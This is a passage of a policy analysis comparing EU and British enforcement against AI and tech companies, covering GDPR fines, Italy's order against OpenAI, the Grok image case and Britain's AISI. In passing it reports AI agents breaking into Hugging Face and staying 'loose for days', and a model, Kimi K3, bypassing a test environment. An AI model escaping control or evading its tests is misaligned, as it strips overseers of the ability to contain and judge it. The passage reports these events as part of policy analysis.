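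Ireland has issued some very large fines, but slowly:

| Case | Inquiry opened | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information | December 2018 | September 2021 | €225 million |
| Instagram, children's data | September 2020 | September 2022 | €405 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million |

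The other authorities made two of these fines much larger. Ireland had proposed €30–50 million for WhatsApp and no fine for Meta's transfers, and the board overruled it both times. Ireland's regulator may have been lenient because the country's economy depends heavily on the companies it supervises. American state bank examiners were similarly more lenient than federal ones towards local banks. But the Irish regulator may instead have been more worried about losing in court.

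The GDPR therefore shares a weakness of centralised enforcement, because a complaint about a large company can wait years for one national authority to act while the others can only press it to hurry. It also has a strength of overlapping authority, because the others are an effective check on leniency once that authority produces a decision. The EU has since adopted deadlines for these investigations, generally 12 to 15 months, which will apply from 2027.

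Italy's case against OpenAI shows how an authority acts when it does not have to wait for others. In March 2023 OpenAI had no European base, so any national authority could act alone. On 30 March, ten days after a leak of users' data, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. No other Western regulator had forced a leading AI developer to change its main product so quickly.

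The penalty was less successful. The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then Italy could also no longer act alone, because OpenAI had set up a base in Dublin in February 2024 and Ireland had become the lead authority. Under the GDPR, a company can choose its main regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. One of the better arguments for the AI Office is that companies cannot do this under the AI Act's rules for models, which have only one enforcer.

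### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. It produced sexualised pictures of women and some of children, and posted them publicly. Authorities in several countries responded under different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers | Reported the images to prosecutors |
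| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Demanded an explanation from X |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X | Limited image requests to Grok on X to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | X | Said it would stop Grok putting real people in revealing clothing |
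| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Britain's data regulator | Opened an investigation under data protection law |
| 17 February | Ireland's data regulator | Opened an inquiry under the GDPR |

The Commission, which alone enforces the largest platforms' main duties under the Digital Services Act, opened its investigation two weeks after Ofcom did. The delay made little difference, because the Commission had already secured the documents and X had already announced its main changes. Nobody can say which regulator prompted those changes, since Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, newspapers had covered the images for two weeks, and Ofcom could in principle have asked a court to block X in Britain.

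Independent powers helped here because no authority had to wait for another, but even together those powers did not cover everything. Ofcom said it could not investigate image creation in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. The British government promised in February to close that gap.

The AI Act also did not ban tools for undressing people, and the AI Office could not yet enforce anything. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Omnibus added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. If the same thing happened now, the AI Office would have sole authority under the AI Act over Grok on X, but the Digital Services Act, data protection law and criminal law would still apply separately. Article 75a bars the Commission from using information it collects under that article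 for any other law, so it might have to ask X for the same documents twice.

The Grok case is a poor guide to enforcement on dangerous capabilities, however, because the images appeared in public, any official could recognise the harm, and the victims complained. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been loose for days before anyone outside the companies knew.

The Commission's case against X also shows that a central enforcer can be slow. It opened its first Digital Services Act case against the company in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, for a misleading verification system and other transparency failures. Senior American officials called the fine an attack on American companies. The Commission will face the same pressure if it penalises OpenAI or Anthropic, and a national data regulator would probably face less.

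### Britain's testers and regulators

Britain separates expertise from legal power more sharply than the EU does. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers and publishes many of its findings. It launched as a small team in November 2023 and now has more than 100 technical staff, compared with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit this June. But it had no power to make Moonshot act after Kimi K3 bypassed one of its test environments.

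The regulators that can give orders deal with particular uses of AI:

- Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for failing to deal with illegal content.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.
- The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of turnover for breaches of competition or consumer law.
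- The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how banks and other financial firms use AI.

These maximum fines are mostly higher than those for models under the EU AI Act. Yet none of these regulators has a clear power to block a model's release on the grounds that it is good at hacking. If AISI found such a model a week before launch, it could warn the developer and tell ministers, but Ofcom could do little until illegal content appeared on a service it regulates.

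The four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which three of them founded in 2020. They use it to plan joint research and share staff expertise, and have run a joint advice service for companies whose questions involve more than one regulator. The forum cannot give its members orders or settle disputes between them. AISI has the country's best testers but is not a member, so it has no formal role alongside the regulators that might act on its results.

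Regulating how AI is used has a further weakness. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study that Microsoft helped to fund, examine British rules on online platforms, data and finance alongside the EU AI Act. They point out that regulators assume a company can foresee and control the risks of its own activity. But a bank that uses an AI agent may not know about the model's limits and failures that the developer knows about, and the developer doesn't know how the bank will use the agent. Fining the bank may make it more careful but cannot fix problems in the model itself.

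British governments have known about this gap for some time. In 2023 a Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators and five non-binding principles. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. Ministers then delayed the bill, first for months and in mid-2025 for at least another year. According to press reports, they were reluctant to diverge from the Trump administration and wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law since.

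The ministers' priorities seem to explain this delay better than divided authority does. Ofcom and the ICO had no veto over the bill, and the government had a large enough majority to pass it.

### Centralisation, resources or legal clarity

The biggest difference between the EU and Britain is that the EU has a binding law on advanced models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission could question OpenAI under threat of a fine, while AISI could only ask for voluntary answers. The Commission's advantage comes more from the law than from centralisation. If Parliament had given AISI the same powers over models and left Ofcom and the ICO unchanged, Britain would still have several regulators but could have sent the same questions, probably with more people to check the answers.

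Centralisation has helped in two narrower ways. It let the EU start on time while most member states were late with their paperwork, and it stops developers from choosing their regulator, which companies can do under the GDPR. But it also makes enforcement depend on the Commission's willingness to act. Under the GDPR, other authorities forced Ireland's regulator to be stricter, whereas only a court can do that to the Commission, and only in some circumstances.

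Resources have probably mattered less so far, because sending questions takes few staff. They will matter more once the AI Office has to judge the replies. A developer can describe its containment measures in hundreds of pages, and 36 people cannot verify such claims for every large company. AISI's experience suggests that a government can recruit good testers if it pays for them, so the lack of resources is the easiest of the EU's weaknesses to fix.

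This assessment rests on four months of European enforcement, too short a period to judge the results. Ireland's first GDPR fine on a large technology company, €450,000 for Twitter, came 31 months after that law took effect, and nobody could have predicted the €1.2 billion fine for Meta from it. The absence of AI Act fines by December 2026 is weak evidence that the AI Office is timid. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic will be more informative. If either company argues that the research exemption covers its agents, the AI Office will have to drop the point or defend it before the EU's Court of Justice, perhaps for years. Until the court rules, developers will not know for certain what the AI Office can require of them before they release a model.
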